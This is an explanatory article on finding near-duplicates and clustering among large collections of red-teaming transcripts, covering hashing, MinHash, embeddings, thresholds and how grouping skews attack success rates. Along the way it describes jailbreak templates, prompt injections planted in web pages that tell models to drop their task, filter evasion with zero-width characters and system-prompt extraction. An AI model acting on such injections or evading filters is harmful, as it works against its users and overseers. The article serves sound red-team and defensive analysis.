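# Clustering and near-duplicate detection for large collections of attack transcripts

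## Why group attack transcripts, and what counts as the same attack?

Red teaming means attacking an AI model on purpose to learn how it fails. The attackers may be people or other language models trained or prompted to attack. Each attempt produces a transcript of the attacker's messages, the model's replies and any calls the model made to outside tools. Thousands of transcripts soon accumulate, many of them copies or small variations of one another, and no team can read them all carefully. Near-duplicate detection finds transcripts so similar that a reviewer who has read one learns nothing new from the other. Clustering sorts transcripts into groups without predefined categories.

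Many of the attacks are jailbreaks, which target a model's safety training to get content it would normally refuse. Others are prompt injections, in which the attacker's text overrides the instructions of the application or its user, often from inside a web page or email that the model reads. In both, it helps to separate the payload, which states what the attacker wants, from the template, a wrapper that can be reused with hundreds of payloads.

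An attack may fail because the model resisted or only because a tool was broken, and a log of successes and failures doesn't show which. *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, a guide from the UK AI Security Institute, treats finding out the cause as a main reason to analyse transcripts.

### Where the repeats come from

In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) built PICorpus by merging twenty public prompt-injection datasets, 868,374 records in all. They deleted 423,876 exact duplicates (48.8%), which left 444,498 distinct attack instructions. That rate isn't typical, because about 95% of the deletions came from two sources. The dataset behind TaskTracker, a detector of injected instructions, shrank from 321,888 rows to 4,190, and the 2024 SaTML capture-the-flag, a hacking competition, went from 131,637 submissions to 47,682. The corpus still contains plenty of repetition,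 because Damianakis and Psounis compared strings byte for byte and so kept copies that differed only by an extra space. They left another competition, LLMail-Inject, out of their main frequency counts because its near-duplicate templates would have dominated the results.

Competitions fill up this way because the organisers log every submission, whether or not it works. Only about 2% of the distinct submissions to LLMail-Inject and SaTML achieved their objective. The HackAPrompt contest allowed up to 500 submissions a day and deducted points for length, according to *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023), so a contestant with a working prompt had good reason to send it again a few words shorter. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a later contest in hiding instructions in what AI agents read, where 464 people produced 271,588 chats, or about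 585 each, after the removal of identical attacks.

Outside competitions, people share jailbreak templates with each other. From early 2023 to 2024, users could upload templates to a website called JailbreakChat and vote on them, and the most popular appeared at the top of the page (*JailbreaksOverTime*, 2025). *Do Anything Now* (2023) suggests a plausible life cycle in which a prompt that works spreads across platforms and picks up variants, while one that attracts no interest soon disappears. Over 90% of the 131 groups of related prompts in that study had fewer than nine members.

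Website owners reuse wording too. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports finding 15,387 instructions to AI systems planted in real web pages and server responses, and reducing them to 363 templates. Fifty-four templates covered 95% of the instances, and 144 appeared only once.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

Automated attackers repeat themselves more loosely, because a language model that samples its words at random can write the same attack many times without producing the same string. Comparing strings misses much of this repetition, so researchers compare embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model called an encoder produces from a text. The encoder is trained to give similar texts embeddings that are close together. The lists are long (5,120 numbers each in the main encoder that Damianakis and Psounis used), but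 the arithmetic is the same for lists of two numbers.

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings *a* and *b*:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

For the vectors *a* = (3, 4) and *b* = (4, 3), multiplying the matching entries and adding gives 12 + 12 = 24. Each vector has length √(9 + 16) = 5, so their cosine similarity is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96, and they point in nearly the same direction. The vector (6, 8) is twice as long as *a* but has a similarity of exactly 1 with it, because only direction counts. The vector (4, −3) is at a right angle to *a*, so their similarity is 0. Some papers report cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity, or 0.04 for *a* and *b*. A similarity threshold is the value at or above which a team treats two transcripts as duplicates. *a* and *b* would count as duplicates at a threshold of 0.95 but not at 0.97.

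Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, used this measure to follow an attacker model through three training runs, and found that its attacks became more repetitive as they became more successful. Training rewarded only successful attacks. At each checkpoint the model wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests, and Tava counted attacks on the same request as near-duplicates if their similarity was above 0.95. The share of near-duplicates rose from between 0 and 4.5% before training to between 13 and 21% at the end, while the share of requests on which the first attack succeeded rose from at most 4% to between 58 and 81%. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), whose result Tava set out to reproduce, also describes an attacker that "tends to collapse onto a narrow set of framings".

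Three runs with single-message attacks are not much to generalise from, and *GPT-Red* (2026) is a counter-example. It reports strong diversity from an automated attacker even within one training environment, though its developers judged this by reading samples. The narrowing is also hard to train away. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes adding a reward for attacks with a low average cosine similarity to a reference set. In one setting, this made attacks more varied but slightly less successful on familiar tasks. Under some training settings, it made the training collapse.

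Most of the attacks in Tava's runs stayed below the 0.95 similarity cutoff to the end, even though the average distance between attacks on the same request had fallen by more than a third. Tava warns that paraphrases can share a template and still score below the cutoff. Someone still has to decide what kind of sameness the score should represent.

### Four ways for two attacks to be the same

Suppose an attacker writes a template that asks the model to answer as a character in a novel, then inserts a request for a phishing email.

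- An **exact copy** is the same text, byte for byte. Software finds it by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints of a text.
- A **near-duplicate** renames the character or drops a comma.
- The **same template with a different payload** keeps the novel and asks for malware.
- The **same method in different words** has another plot, another character, perhaps another language, and still uses fiction as the excuse.

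All the transcripts that share a method, whatever their wording or payload, make up an attack family.

Even exact matching requires a judgement about which text to compare. Where Damianakis and Psounis could separate template from payload, they compared templates with a placeholder in the payload's position, so two records with the same wrapper and different requests counted as exact duplicates. The organisers of the agent contest removed an identical attack only if it had the same target model and the same target behaviour, so one string sent to two models stayed in the data as two attacks. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark of harmful instruction packages for AI agents, treats byte identity, identity after a light clean-up of the text, and similarity of structure as separate relations. Matching by byte identity removed 852 records (10.1%), and matching after the clean-up merged only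 23 more.

Near-duplicates are hard to identify when a long template surrounds a short payload. Changing one noun in a 400-word wrapper may barely change the embedding, even if it turns an embarrassing request into a dangerous one. Those two transcripts are not near-duplicates by the definition above, because a reviewer can't learn about one by reading the other, but a cosine threshold may well group them together. A model may also refuse one copy of an attack and comply with the next, so it is sensible to compare only the attacker's text and tally the outcomes for each group.

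A shared method is the hardest kind of similarity to detect. An ordinary sentence encoder places text by its meaning, including its topic and payload, so two attacks that make the same request by different methods can lie closer together than two that use the same method for different requests. Damianakis and Psounis had partial success in steering an encoder towards method.

The number of groups depends heavily on the relation used to compare attacks. Khodayari and colleagues collected 15,387 web injections. Grouping them by word overlap gives 363 templates, while grouping them by what the attacker wants gives six objectives. Because prompts with the same intent could differ greatly in wording, the researchers identified the objectives by grouping the prompts by embedding and then labelling the groups by hand. Grouping by technique would barely divide the collection, since 99% of the injections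 explicitly tell the model to drop its task and do something else.

### The right grouping depends on the use

If the aim is to save reading time, the transcripts to merge are near-duplicates. A team can be cautious about merging them, because a missed pair takes a reviewer only an extra minute to read, whereas a wrong merge may hide an attack.

Counting vulnerabilities calls for coarser groups, one for each underlying weakness. In software security, the place where a program crashes helps identify the weakness. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025) describes an automated bug-finder that treated two crashes as one bug if they happened at the same line of the same source file. Crashes at different lines could still come from one flaw, so three language models compared the crash reports, and the system merged them if two models voted to. In AI red teaming, a successful role-play attack produces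 no crash location. Counting attack families is the nearest substitute, but it is rough because one repair may stop several families or only part of one.

Different payloads in one template are worth keeping in a test set that is meant to show which requests the template can carry. But if the same template appears in both the training and test examples for a defence, the defence may pass by recognising the template. *MaliciousSkillBench* uses its structural groups when it divides its data. *WildFakeToolBench* (2026), which tests detectors of AI-generated images, has a good rule for doubtful cases. The language model that removes its duplicates is instructed to count two methods as the same only if a coding agent would write essentially the same tool for both, and to keep them separate when it is unsure.

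Someone looking for a new attack method, by contrast, needs broader groups. Every familiar attack, however it is worded, should fall into a family that reviewers already know, so that an unfamiliar one stands out. Removing near-duplicates helps, but reviewers still have to read the reworded versions of old attacks.

### An invented collection of 10,000 transcripts

Numbers make the stakes plainer. The following collection is invented.

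| Group | Families | Transcripts | Success rate | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copies of one template | 1 | 6,000 | 50% | 3,000 |
| Ordinary families | 40 | 3,990 | 10% each | 399 |
| Rare family | 1 | 10 | 100% | 10 |
| Total | 42 | 10,000 | | 3,409 |

The attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model did what the attacker wanted, is 3,409/10,000 = 34.1% when every transcript counts equally. It is (0.5 + 40 × 0.1 + 1)/42 = 13.1% when each of the 42 families counts equally.

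The 34.1% figure is the probability that a transcript drawn at random from this log is a success. It would also estimate the risk in real use if real attackers sent the same attacks in the same proportions, but a red team can seldom guarantee that. One template accounts for 88% of the successes. If an automated attacker added another 10,000 copies of it, with the same success rate, the figure would rise to 42.0% with no change in the model.

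The family average would not change. It measures how often a method works if one picks the method at random, and it gives the ten rare transcripts the same weight as the 6,000 copies. Its weakness is that it depends on how someone divided the transcripts into families. Splitting the big template into ten "families" by its wording raises the average to 19.6%. Mistakenly merging the rare family into one of the forty ordinary ones lowers the average to 11.2% and hides the only attack that never fails.

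Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that a success rate estimates a quantity that depends on the attack goals in the sample and the rule for adding up attempts. They give the example of a prompt that works 1% of the time. Over 392 tries, it has about a 98% chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of succeeding at least once. Under an "at least one success" rule, all 42 families in the invented collection would count as successful, and the rate would be 100%. None of these figures measures how much harm a success would do.

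The team first decides why it is grouping the transcripts, because the purpose determines what counts as the same attack. UK AISI's seven-stage sequence also starts with the purpose. The team then chooses the text to compare, which could be the attacker's messages alone, the whole transcript, or the template with its payload masked. Next it removes duplicates, keeping one representative of each group and recording how many transcripts and successes the group contained. Otherwise, 6,000 near-copies would dominate the later steps. The team clusters the remaining transcripts, and a person or a language model labels each cluster. Finally, reviewers check the clusters and labels against transcripts they have read themselves, before anyone relies on a count of attack families or an average over them.

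## How are near-duplicates found among thousands of transcripts?

A program can find every exact copy in a single pass through the collection. It uses a function such as SHA-256 to compute a 256-bit fingerprint of each transcript, whatever its length, and checks whether that fingerprint has already appeared. Identical texts always produce the same fingerprint, and different texts practically never do. For 10,000 transcripts, this takes about a second.

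One extra space changes the fingerprint completely, so most pipelines normalise the text first. *CORTEX* (2026), a system for organising web text, converts variant forms of a character to one standard form, collapses runs of spaces and line breaks, and removes control characters and invisible zero-width characters. *UltraData-Code* (2026), a paper on cleaning a huge collection of program code, also lowercases the text and removes accents. *MaliciousSkillBench* makes milder changes, tidying line endings and blank lines but leaving capitals, punctuation and code alone.

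Mild normalisation suits attack transcripts because an odd character may be what makes an attack work. Damianakis and Psounis list tampering with how well a text can be inspected among their six mechanisms of prompt injection. If an attacker gets past a filter by inserting zero-width characters, heavy normalisation makes the attack identical to the plain version that the filter stopped, and the program discards one of them as a duplicate. A team that normalises heavily should at least list the transcripts that matched only after normalisation, so that someone can review them.

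The search also has to cover the whole collection at once. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026), a study of tools for AI agents, an early version of the code removed duplicates file by file, so it missed repeats across files and inflated one measured figure by fourteen points. A red team that removes duplicates from each day's log separately will likewise miss repeats across days.

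### Edit distance

Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. It catches near-duplicates that differ by typos, swapped names or dropped commas, and a reviewer can immediately see what the number means.

Edit distance is slow to compute, however. The standard algorithm fills in a grid with one cell for each pair of characters, one from each text, so comparing two texts of 2,000 characters takes four million steps. Ten thousand transcripts make 10,000 × 9,999/2 = 49,995,000 pairs. If each transcript is that long, comparing every pair at a billion steps a second would take about 56 hours. Faster algorithms exist, but edit distance is more useful for checking pairs already found by a faster method. It also exaggerates the effect of reordering. Moving a 300-character paragraph from the end of an attack to the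 beginning can take 600 edits, though a reader would hardly notice the change.

### MinHash and banding

MinHash finds texts that share most of their wording, and with a technique called banding it can do so without comparing every pair. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that MinHash flagged 31.32% of 13,197 real prompts to chatbots as duplicates, while exact matching flagged 5.81%.

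The program begins by cutting each text into overlapping sequences of words or characters. The sentence "the tall man walked slowly down the street" contains six three-word sequences, from "the tall man" to "down the street". The Jaccard similarity of two texts is the number of distinct sequences they share, divided by the number that occur in either:

J(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

Replacing "street" with "road" changes one sequence, so the two sentences share five of seven sequences and J = 5/7 = 0.71. Replacing "walked" with "ran" changes three and lowers J to 3/9 = 0.33, so in a short text one word can determine whether a pair counts as near-duplicates. In a 400-word text, the same kind of change leaves J at 395/401 = 0.985.

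Next, the program uses a hash function to give every distinct sequence an effectively random number, and it records the smallest number in each text. Every sequence that occurs in *A* or *B* is equally likely to have the smallest number overall. The two texts have the same minimum exactly when the sequence with that number occurs in both. The chance that the minimums agree is therefore the share of these sequences that occur in both texts, which is J.

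One agreement is weak evidence of similarity, so the program repeats the procedure with, for example, 100 hash functions. Each text then has a signature of 100 minimums, and the fraction of positions where two signatures agree estimates J. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) gives the standard error of this estimate as √(J(1 − J)/*k*) for *k* hash functions, which is 0.04 when J = 0.8 and *k* = 100.

There are still 50 million pairs of signatures. Banding avoids most of the comparisons by cutting each signature into *b* bands of *r* numbers, or rows. Two texts become candidates only if they agree on every number in at least one band, and the program finds them by the same kind of table look-up that it uses for exact copies. All the numbers in one band agree with probability Jʳ. The band fails with probability 1 − Jʳ, and all *b* bands fail with probability (1 − Jʳ)ᵇ. The chance that a pair becomes a candidate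 is therefore

1 − (1 − Jʳ)ᵇ

Take 20 bands of 5 rows. For a pair at J = 0.8, one band agrees with probability 0.8⁵ = 0.328, and the chance that all twenty fail is 0.672²⁰, or about 0.0004. The program catches 99.96% of such pairs. At J = 0.3 it catches about 5%. Some settings in *UltraData-Code* require two or three matching bands instead of one, which removes most of the weak candidates at little cost:

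| Jaccard similarity | At least one band matches | At least two bands match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02% | under 0.001% |
| 0.3 | 4.7% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 47.0% | 12.8% |
| 0.7 | 97.5% | 87.3% |
| 0.8 | 99.96% | 99.6% |

Most pairs in a varied collection share very little wording. If all 49,995,000 pairs had J = 0.1, banding with one required match would propose only about 10,000 of them. That is few enough for the program to compute the exact Jaccard similarity of each candidate and reject those below the threshold. Every accepted pair then meets the threshold, but, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) points out, the program may still have missed some pairs that do.

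Most of the misses lie near the threshold. *From Zero to Hero* (2026) describes cleaning an Armenian web corpus with 14 bands of 8 rows and a threshold of 0.72. By the formula, a pair exactly at that threshold has only a 65% chance of becoming a candidate. A second tool, run on a sample of 100,000 documents, agreed with the first on 99.2% of the documents but reproduced only 71.9% of the duplicate groups exactly. Groups that both tools found had a median Jaccard similarity of 0.79, against 0.62 for groups that only one found. The tools also cut the text into different sequences, which may explain some of the disagreement. Even so, it is wise to choose bands that catch nearly every pair at the threshold and let the exact check remove the extra candidates. The settings in *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), 14 bands of 8 rows with a threshold of 0.8, would miss about 8% of the pairs at the threshold.

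SimHash is another kind of fingerprint, and it gives texts with similar wording fingerprints that differ in only a few bits. *Institutional Books* (2026) describes cutting 128-bit fingerprints into six bands and accepting pairs that differ in at most five bits. Five differing bits can affect at most five bands, so every qualifying pair matches in at least one band and the search can't miss it by chance. This guarantee applies only to the fingerprints, which are a rough summary of the text.

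None of these methods accounts for meaning. Paraphrases and translations share few sequences with the original and get low scores. The opposite error, giving a high score to transcripts with different requests, is more dangerous for a red team. If an attacker swaps one ten-word request for another inside a 400-word wrapper, J is still 396/420 = 0.94, and a filter with a threshold of 0.85 will discard one of the two transcripts regardless of the request it contains. *Fine-T2I* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did not use MinHash for this reason. Many of its 44.8 million image prompts, which were written by a language model, had similar phrasing but differed in an important detail.

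### Comparing embeddings

Embeddings catch many of the paraphrases that MinHash misses. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), researchers generated reworded versions of programming and reasoning problems. In most cases, cosine similarity between embeddings separated the reworded duplicates better than several measures of word overlap. An attacker who rewords a prompt to escape a filter may change it more than the researchers changed these problems.

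Producing the embeddings is the slow part. With 384 numbers per embedding, comparing all 49,995,000 pairs afterwards takes about 19 billion multiplications, or a few seconds on an ordinary computer. CuratorKIT, an open-source library for preparing training data by Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), falls back on this brute-force comparison when no faster search software is installed. A red team with 10,000 transcripts can do the same, but a million transcripts make about ten thousand times as many pairs, and brute force becomes slow.

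A nearest-neighbour index arranges the embeddings so that each search examines only a small part of the collection. Some indexes divide the space into cells and search the cells nearest to the query. Others link each embedding to several of its neighbours and follow the links towards the query. These indexes make searches much faster, but most are approximate and occasionally miss a true neighbour. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that SemHash, a tool built on such an index, processed 1.8 million text records in 83 seconds without a graphics card.

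Many indexes measure straight-line distance instead of cosine similarity. The two give the same ranking if every embedding has length 1, because the squared distance then equals 2 − 2 × cosine. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) uses this identity to recognise duplicates. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) become (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) when scaled to length 1. Their cosine similarity is 0.96, and their squared distance is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, which equals 2 − 2 × 0.96.

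Searching an index for every neighbour above the similarity threshold works better than retrieving a fixed number. If each search returns 20 results and a template has 6,000 copies, close copies will crowd out the looser variants.

In *SemDeDup*, Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023) used a simpler method. They sorted the embeddings into coarse clusters with k-means and compared only pairs within the same cluster. K-means places *k* centres, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps. If *n* items fall into *k* clusters of equal size, the number of comparisons drops from the order of *n*² to *n*²/*k*. For 440 million images and 50,000 clusters, they estimated a drop from 1.9 × 10¹⁷ comparisons to 4.6 × 10¹².

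Attack transcripts are unlikely to fall into equal clusters. One hundred clusters of 100 transcripts would leave only 495,000 pairs to compare, but in the invented collection from the previous section, the 6,000 copies of one template would probably land in a single cluster and alone contribute 17,997,000 pairs.

A bigger problem is that the program never compares duplicates that fall in different clusters. Using fewer, larger clusters misses fewer of these pairs but takes more computation. Ma and colleagues divided their prompts into 128 groups, removed duplicates within each group, and then searched for duplicates across groups, using a cosine threshold of 0.8 both times. This left 5.56 million prompts, about one in eight of the original set.

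The choice of encoder also affects which transcripts are identified as near-duplicates. Abbas and colleagues took their text embeddings from a small general-purpose language model. The documentation for NVIDIA's *Semantic Deduplication*, a current implementation of their method, advises against such models and recommends encoders trained for sentence embeddings. Its sample configuration cuts each text off at 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), so two long transcripts with the same opening and different endings could get identical embeddings. *ManufactuBERT* (2025) describes encoding a document in chunks and averaging the results, which includes the ending in the comparison, although a short payload still has little effect on the average.

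Even when the encoder reads the whole transcript, embeddings can make texts that differ in one decisive detail look like duplicates. Abbas and colleagues found that the strictest thresholds in their method removed templated web documents in which only a few words changed, such as a name or a place. Removing such pages from training data does a language model little harm, but the few words that differ between two attack transcripts may be the payload.

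This finding seems to conflict with Ma and colleagues' reason for using embeddings, which was that important details varied within similar phrasing. Length may explain part of the difference, since an important detail makes up a larger share of a short image prompt than of a long template. With long templates, a team can't rely on either word overlap or embeddings to tell the payloads apart.

### From pairs to groups

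These methods produce a list of matching pairs, but reviewers need groups. The usual procedure, which *Mix, MinHash, and Match* follows, links every matching pair and treats all texts connected directly or through other texts as one group. It is fast, and the resulting groups don't depend on the order in which the program reads the pairs.

It also creates chains. Suppose *A* and *B* have a cosine similarity of 0.9, as do *B* and *C*. Each pair is then separated by an angle of 25.8°. If *A* and *C* lie on opposite sides of *B*, they are 51.7° apart, and their similarity is only 0.62. A third such link can reduce the similarity between the two ends of the chain to 0.22. Jaccard similarity has the same problem, since two links at 0.8 can connect texts whose similarity is 0.6.

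Those are worst cases, but some attackers come close to producing them. An automated attacker that keeps revising its last attempt may change little at each step, yet end with an attack that has little in common with the first. Embedding spaces also contain hubs, items that are among the nearest neighbours of very many others. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) reports that a normal document appears in 2 to 5% of searches and a hub in 20 to 50% or more. If a hub's similarities are above the threshold, it can link groups that have nothing else in common.

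A program can prevent chains by requiring every member of a group to match the group's representative. If *B* is the representative, *A* and *C* both join, and a reviewer who reads *B* has read something close to each of them. If the program starts with *A* instead, *C* stays out, so the result depends on the order of processing. A stricter rule requires every member to match every other. It never puts *A* and *C* together, so *B* can join only one of them, and two near-duplicates end up in different groups.

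In *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025), the researchers tried linking all matching pairs but settled on hierarchical clustering, which keeps merging the closest groups until the distance between them exceeds a limit. The resulting clusters were individually tight, but some resembled each other.

The representative rule seems best for a team that wants to save reading time, because a transcript joins a group only if it closely matches the one the reviewer will read.

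Very large collections need a compromise. The pipeline in *Olmo 3* (2025), which prepares text for training a language model, first links candidates freely and then re-examines the linked groups. It compares every pair in groups of fewer than 500 documents and runs MinHash again on larger groups, using 200 bands of 31 rows. By the banding formula, this setting catches 99.96% of pairs at J = 0.9 but only 18% of pairs at J = 0.8, so the second pass removes many of the weak links.

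*A systematic Approach to constructing a Chance-and-Risk Matrix for Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2026) describes grouping items by embedding and then computing the share of each group's members that belong to its most common category. A red team could use this quick test to find groups that need a closer look, with the type of harm requested in each payload as the category. If 97% of the payloads in a group are requests for phishing emails and 3% are requests for something else, a reviewer should read the 3%.

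The team also has to choose which transcript to keep from each group. *SomaliWeb v1* keeps the longest text and *CORTEX* the earliest. Abbas and colleagues kept the item least similar to the centre of its cluster, but other choices hardly changed the accuracy of the image model they trained. This result doesn't show which transcript a reviewer should read. A successful attack is usually more informative than a failed copy, and if the outcomes differ, it is worth keeping one transcript for each outcome.

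### Combining word overlap and embeddings

Tools for curating training data often look for shared wording first and then shared meaning. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) describes D4, an early example that ran MinHash and then SemDeDup. According to the survey, researchers had tested such methods only on noisy web text. *ManufactuBERT* reports that the same two steps removed about 80% of a collection of manufacturing documents. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), whose pipeline is closer to red teaming, describes using SHA-256 and then MinHash to screen the training data for a prompt-injection and jailbreak detector.

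CuratorKIT is a library that removes duplicates in three steps. It first removes exact copies by applying SHA-256 to normalised text. It then runs MinHash on sequences of three characters, with a default threshold of 0.85, and automatically chooses bands to suit the threshold. Finally, it compares embeddings, for which Bhattacharjee and colleagues use a threshold of 0.92 in their example. It saves every rejected sample to a separate file with the reason and the step responsible, which is the kind of record a red team needs to trace a wrong merge.

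The library also saves its embedding index between runs, so that samples from an earlier run can't enter the collection again. But when an old attack turns up in a test of a new model, a red team would want the program to add the outcome to that attack's tally instead of discarding the transcript.

Running MinHash before the encoder saves work. If MinHash reduces the 6,000 copies in the invented collection to one and removes nothing else, 4,001 transcripts remain. They form 8,002,000 pairs, 16% of the original number, and the encoder has less than half as much text to process.

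Running both methods misses fewer duplicates, because embeddings may match a paraphrase that MinHash misses. But it also makes the wrong merges of both. If MinHash discards the transcript with the most dangerous payload, the embedding comparison can't recover it. Ma and colleagues avoided this by not using MinHash. A red team can keep MinHash if the program treats each match as a proposed merge and rejects it when the payloads differ. This works only if the program can separate payload from template.

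*CuraWeb* (2026) describes a different safeguard for the embedding step. Most pipelines drop a document after a single match above the threshold, but *CuraWeb* uses a "soft" rule that adds up penalties from several similar neighbours, so one close match isn't enough. For attack transcripts, this would leave many pairs and trios unmerged, which would add little reading time. The rule would still remove a transcript with a new payload inside a template with 6,000 copies, because that transcript has thousands of close neighbours.

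## Where should the similarity threshold be set?

The cosine thresholds mentioned so far range from 0.80, which Ma and colleagues used on image prompts, through 0.92 in the CuratorKIT example, to 0.95 in Tava's experiment. These numbers are comparable only if they come from the same encoder, so 0.95 is not necessarily the strictest. Even with one encoder, a threshold that works on one collection can fail on another, so a team has to find its own.

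### One number, several meanings

*What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) compared six common encoders on 1,379 pairs of texts, nearly all single sentences, that people had rated for similarity. People rated 24.5% of the pairs at 0.8 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The share of pairs with a cosine of at least 0.8 was 17.5% with the encoder all-mpnet and 84.5% with gte-base. At that threshold, precision (the share of accepted pairs that people also rated at least 0.8) was 73% with all-mpnet and 29% with gte-base.

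The encoders largely agreed on which pairs were more alike than others, but their scores were on different scales. An encoder tends to crowd its embeddings into a narrow part of the space, so even unrelated texts point in roughly the same direction. How narrow that part is depends on the encoder's training. *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (2026) reports that random pairs of user queries have an average cosine of about 0 with a MiniLM encoder and between 0.69 and 0.76 with gte-base. The study concerns caches that reuse a stored answer when a new question is close enough to an old one. A cutoff of 0.55 was reasonable with MiniLM but would have matched almost every question to every other with gte-base, so the researchers raised it to 0.85. *An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software* (2026) reports a similar difference for program code,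 where 0.71 is a strong match with BGE-small but the same quality takes about 0.92 with E5-small.

Tacheny's remedy is to translate each encoder's cosines into human ratings. The simplest version fits an S-shaped curve,

g(*s*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*as* + *b*))

where *s* is the cosine, *a* stretches the encoder's range and *b* shifts it. The curve always rises, so it never changes which of two pairs ranks higher. After fitting on 5,749 rated pairs, a threshold of 0.8 on the translated scale gave a precision between 79 and 86% for all six encoders.

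None of the S-shaped curve's translated scores in the test reached 0.9, so a team that set its deduplication threshold there would find no duplicates. Two more flexible curves reach higher scores. A larger limitation is that the translated scores depend on the ratings used to fit the curve. On two datasets whose raters had judged how *related* the sentences were, the encoders still agreed with each other, but their translated scores were too low. A red team can't rely on a curve fitted to everyday sentences to identify duplicate attacks.

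The right threshold depends on the collection as well as the encoder. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes a search of a security language model's training data for passages that overlapped with test questions. Security texts resemble each other by default, partly because they share so much terminology, so the developers raised their threshold to 0.8 to avoid false matches. Attack transcripts probably have the same problem, since many of them share harm-related terms and a few stock openings.

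### What the published thresholds were for

Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, set the threshold at 0.80, using the small sentence encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2. Their system, AdvGuard, detects users who try to extract an application's hidden instructions over several messages, each of which may look harmless. It links each new query to the most similar earlier one if their similarity is above the threshold. A statistical filter then selects groups with unusually strong links, and a classifier labels each group as an attack or not.

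The researchers tried seven thresholds. In their results, recall is the share of attack queries that the system catches, precision is the share of its alarms that are real, and F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Threshold | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 81% | 90% |
| 0.90 | 94% | 97% |
| 0.85 | 99% | 99% |
| 0.80 | 99% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 99% | 100% |
| 0.70 | 100% | 98% |
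| 0.60 | 100% | 96% |

At a threshold of 0.95, nearly all the errors are misses, because related queries aren't linked. At 0.60 the system catches every attack, but its F1 of 96% implies a precision of about 92%, so about 8% of its alerts are false. Between 0.75 and 0.85 the choice hardly matters. These figures measure how well the whole system detects attacks, not how many of the linked queries are duplicates. A wrong link does little damage here because the filter and the classifier still have to agree before the system acts on it. It would do more damage in a program that deletes one transcript from every linked pair, because nothing checks the link before the deletion.

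Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues (2026), in *PHANTOM*, used the same encoder and deleted near-duplicates at a threshold of 0.90. To build a dataset of attacks on models that read both images and text, they first merged harmful requests from four benchmarks with 747 new ones. The sources total 8,063 requests and the finished list has 7,826, so this threshold seems to have removed 237 (2.9%). A threshold of 0.85 would have flagged 376 (4.7%), and 0.80 would have flagged 661 (8.2%). They chose 0.90 because they saw that 0.80 often grouped requests with different meanings, though they don't report how often.

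This comparison covered the written requests. Each finished attack pairs a prompt with an image, and a text encoder processes only the prompt. If an attacker sends the same prompt with a hundred different images, all hundred attacks count as duplicates at any threshold. A red team with such transcripts has to extract the text from the images first or compare the images separately.

Tran, Mai and Le (2026) recommend a threshold of 0.92 in *CREDENCE*, for yet another task and another encoder, BGE-large. Their system splits compound sentences into single claims for fact-checking and drops any claim that repeats another. To test the threshold, they counted repeats in 8,400 outputs at 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95. At 0.80, the share of claims marked as repeats rose by 10 to 11 percentage points, and the extra matches included pairs such as the year of a ruler's birth and the year the reign began.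 At 0.95, the share fell by 2 to 3 points, and the system missed pairs such as "X said Y" and "According to X, Y".

Tran and colleagues place 0.92 in a flat region between 0.90 and 0.95. Looking for such a region is generally a good idea, because a small error in the threshold then does little harm. But this region isn't flat for anyone interested in finding duplicates, because the repeat rate there is at most about 4%, so a fall of 2 to 3 points removes at least half of the repeats.

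Annotators also checked 200 flagged pairs, and the reported breakdown was 71.6% true duplicates, 26.2% near-paraphrases, 2.0% borderline and 0.1% false matches. These percentages are best treated as approximate, since 0.1% of 200 pairs is only a fifth of a pair. The threshold's precision is about 72% if near-paraphrases don't count as duplicates and 98% if they do, and those were the pairs the annotators disagreed about. The check covered only pairs above the threshold, so it doesn't measure how many duplicates the program missed.

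Changing the encoder had mixed effects. When Tran and colleagues used an E5 encoder for the system's internal checks, the share of outputs that passed fell from 90% to 45%, but the quality of the final claims stayed the same. Counting repeats with all-MiniLM-L6-v2 instead of BGE-large changed the repeat rate by at most 0.4 points. A team that changes its encoder may also see little effect on its results, but it has to check.

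### How repetitive are AdvBench and HarmBench?

AdvBench and HarmBench are lists of harmful requests that researchers often use to test models. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) measured how repetitive each list is. Golchin and Wetter work for Labelbox, which sells data-labelling services and so has some commercial interest in the faults of free datasets.

One analysis of AdvBench measured similarity with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, partly because many of the requests begin with the same words, which can push every similarity up, and this encoder was expected to suffer less from the problem than others. An item counted as a duplicate if its similarity to at least one other item in the same list met the threshold. Of AdvBench's 520 items, about 89% were duplicates at a threshold of 0.85, over 45% at 0.95, and over 11% at 0.99.

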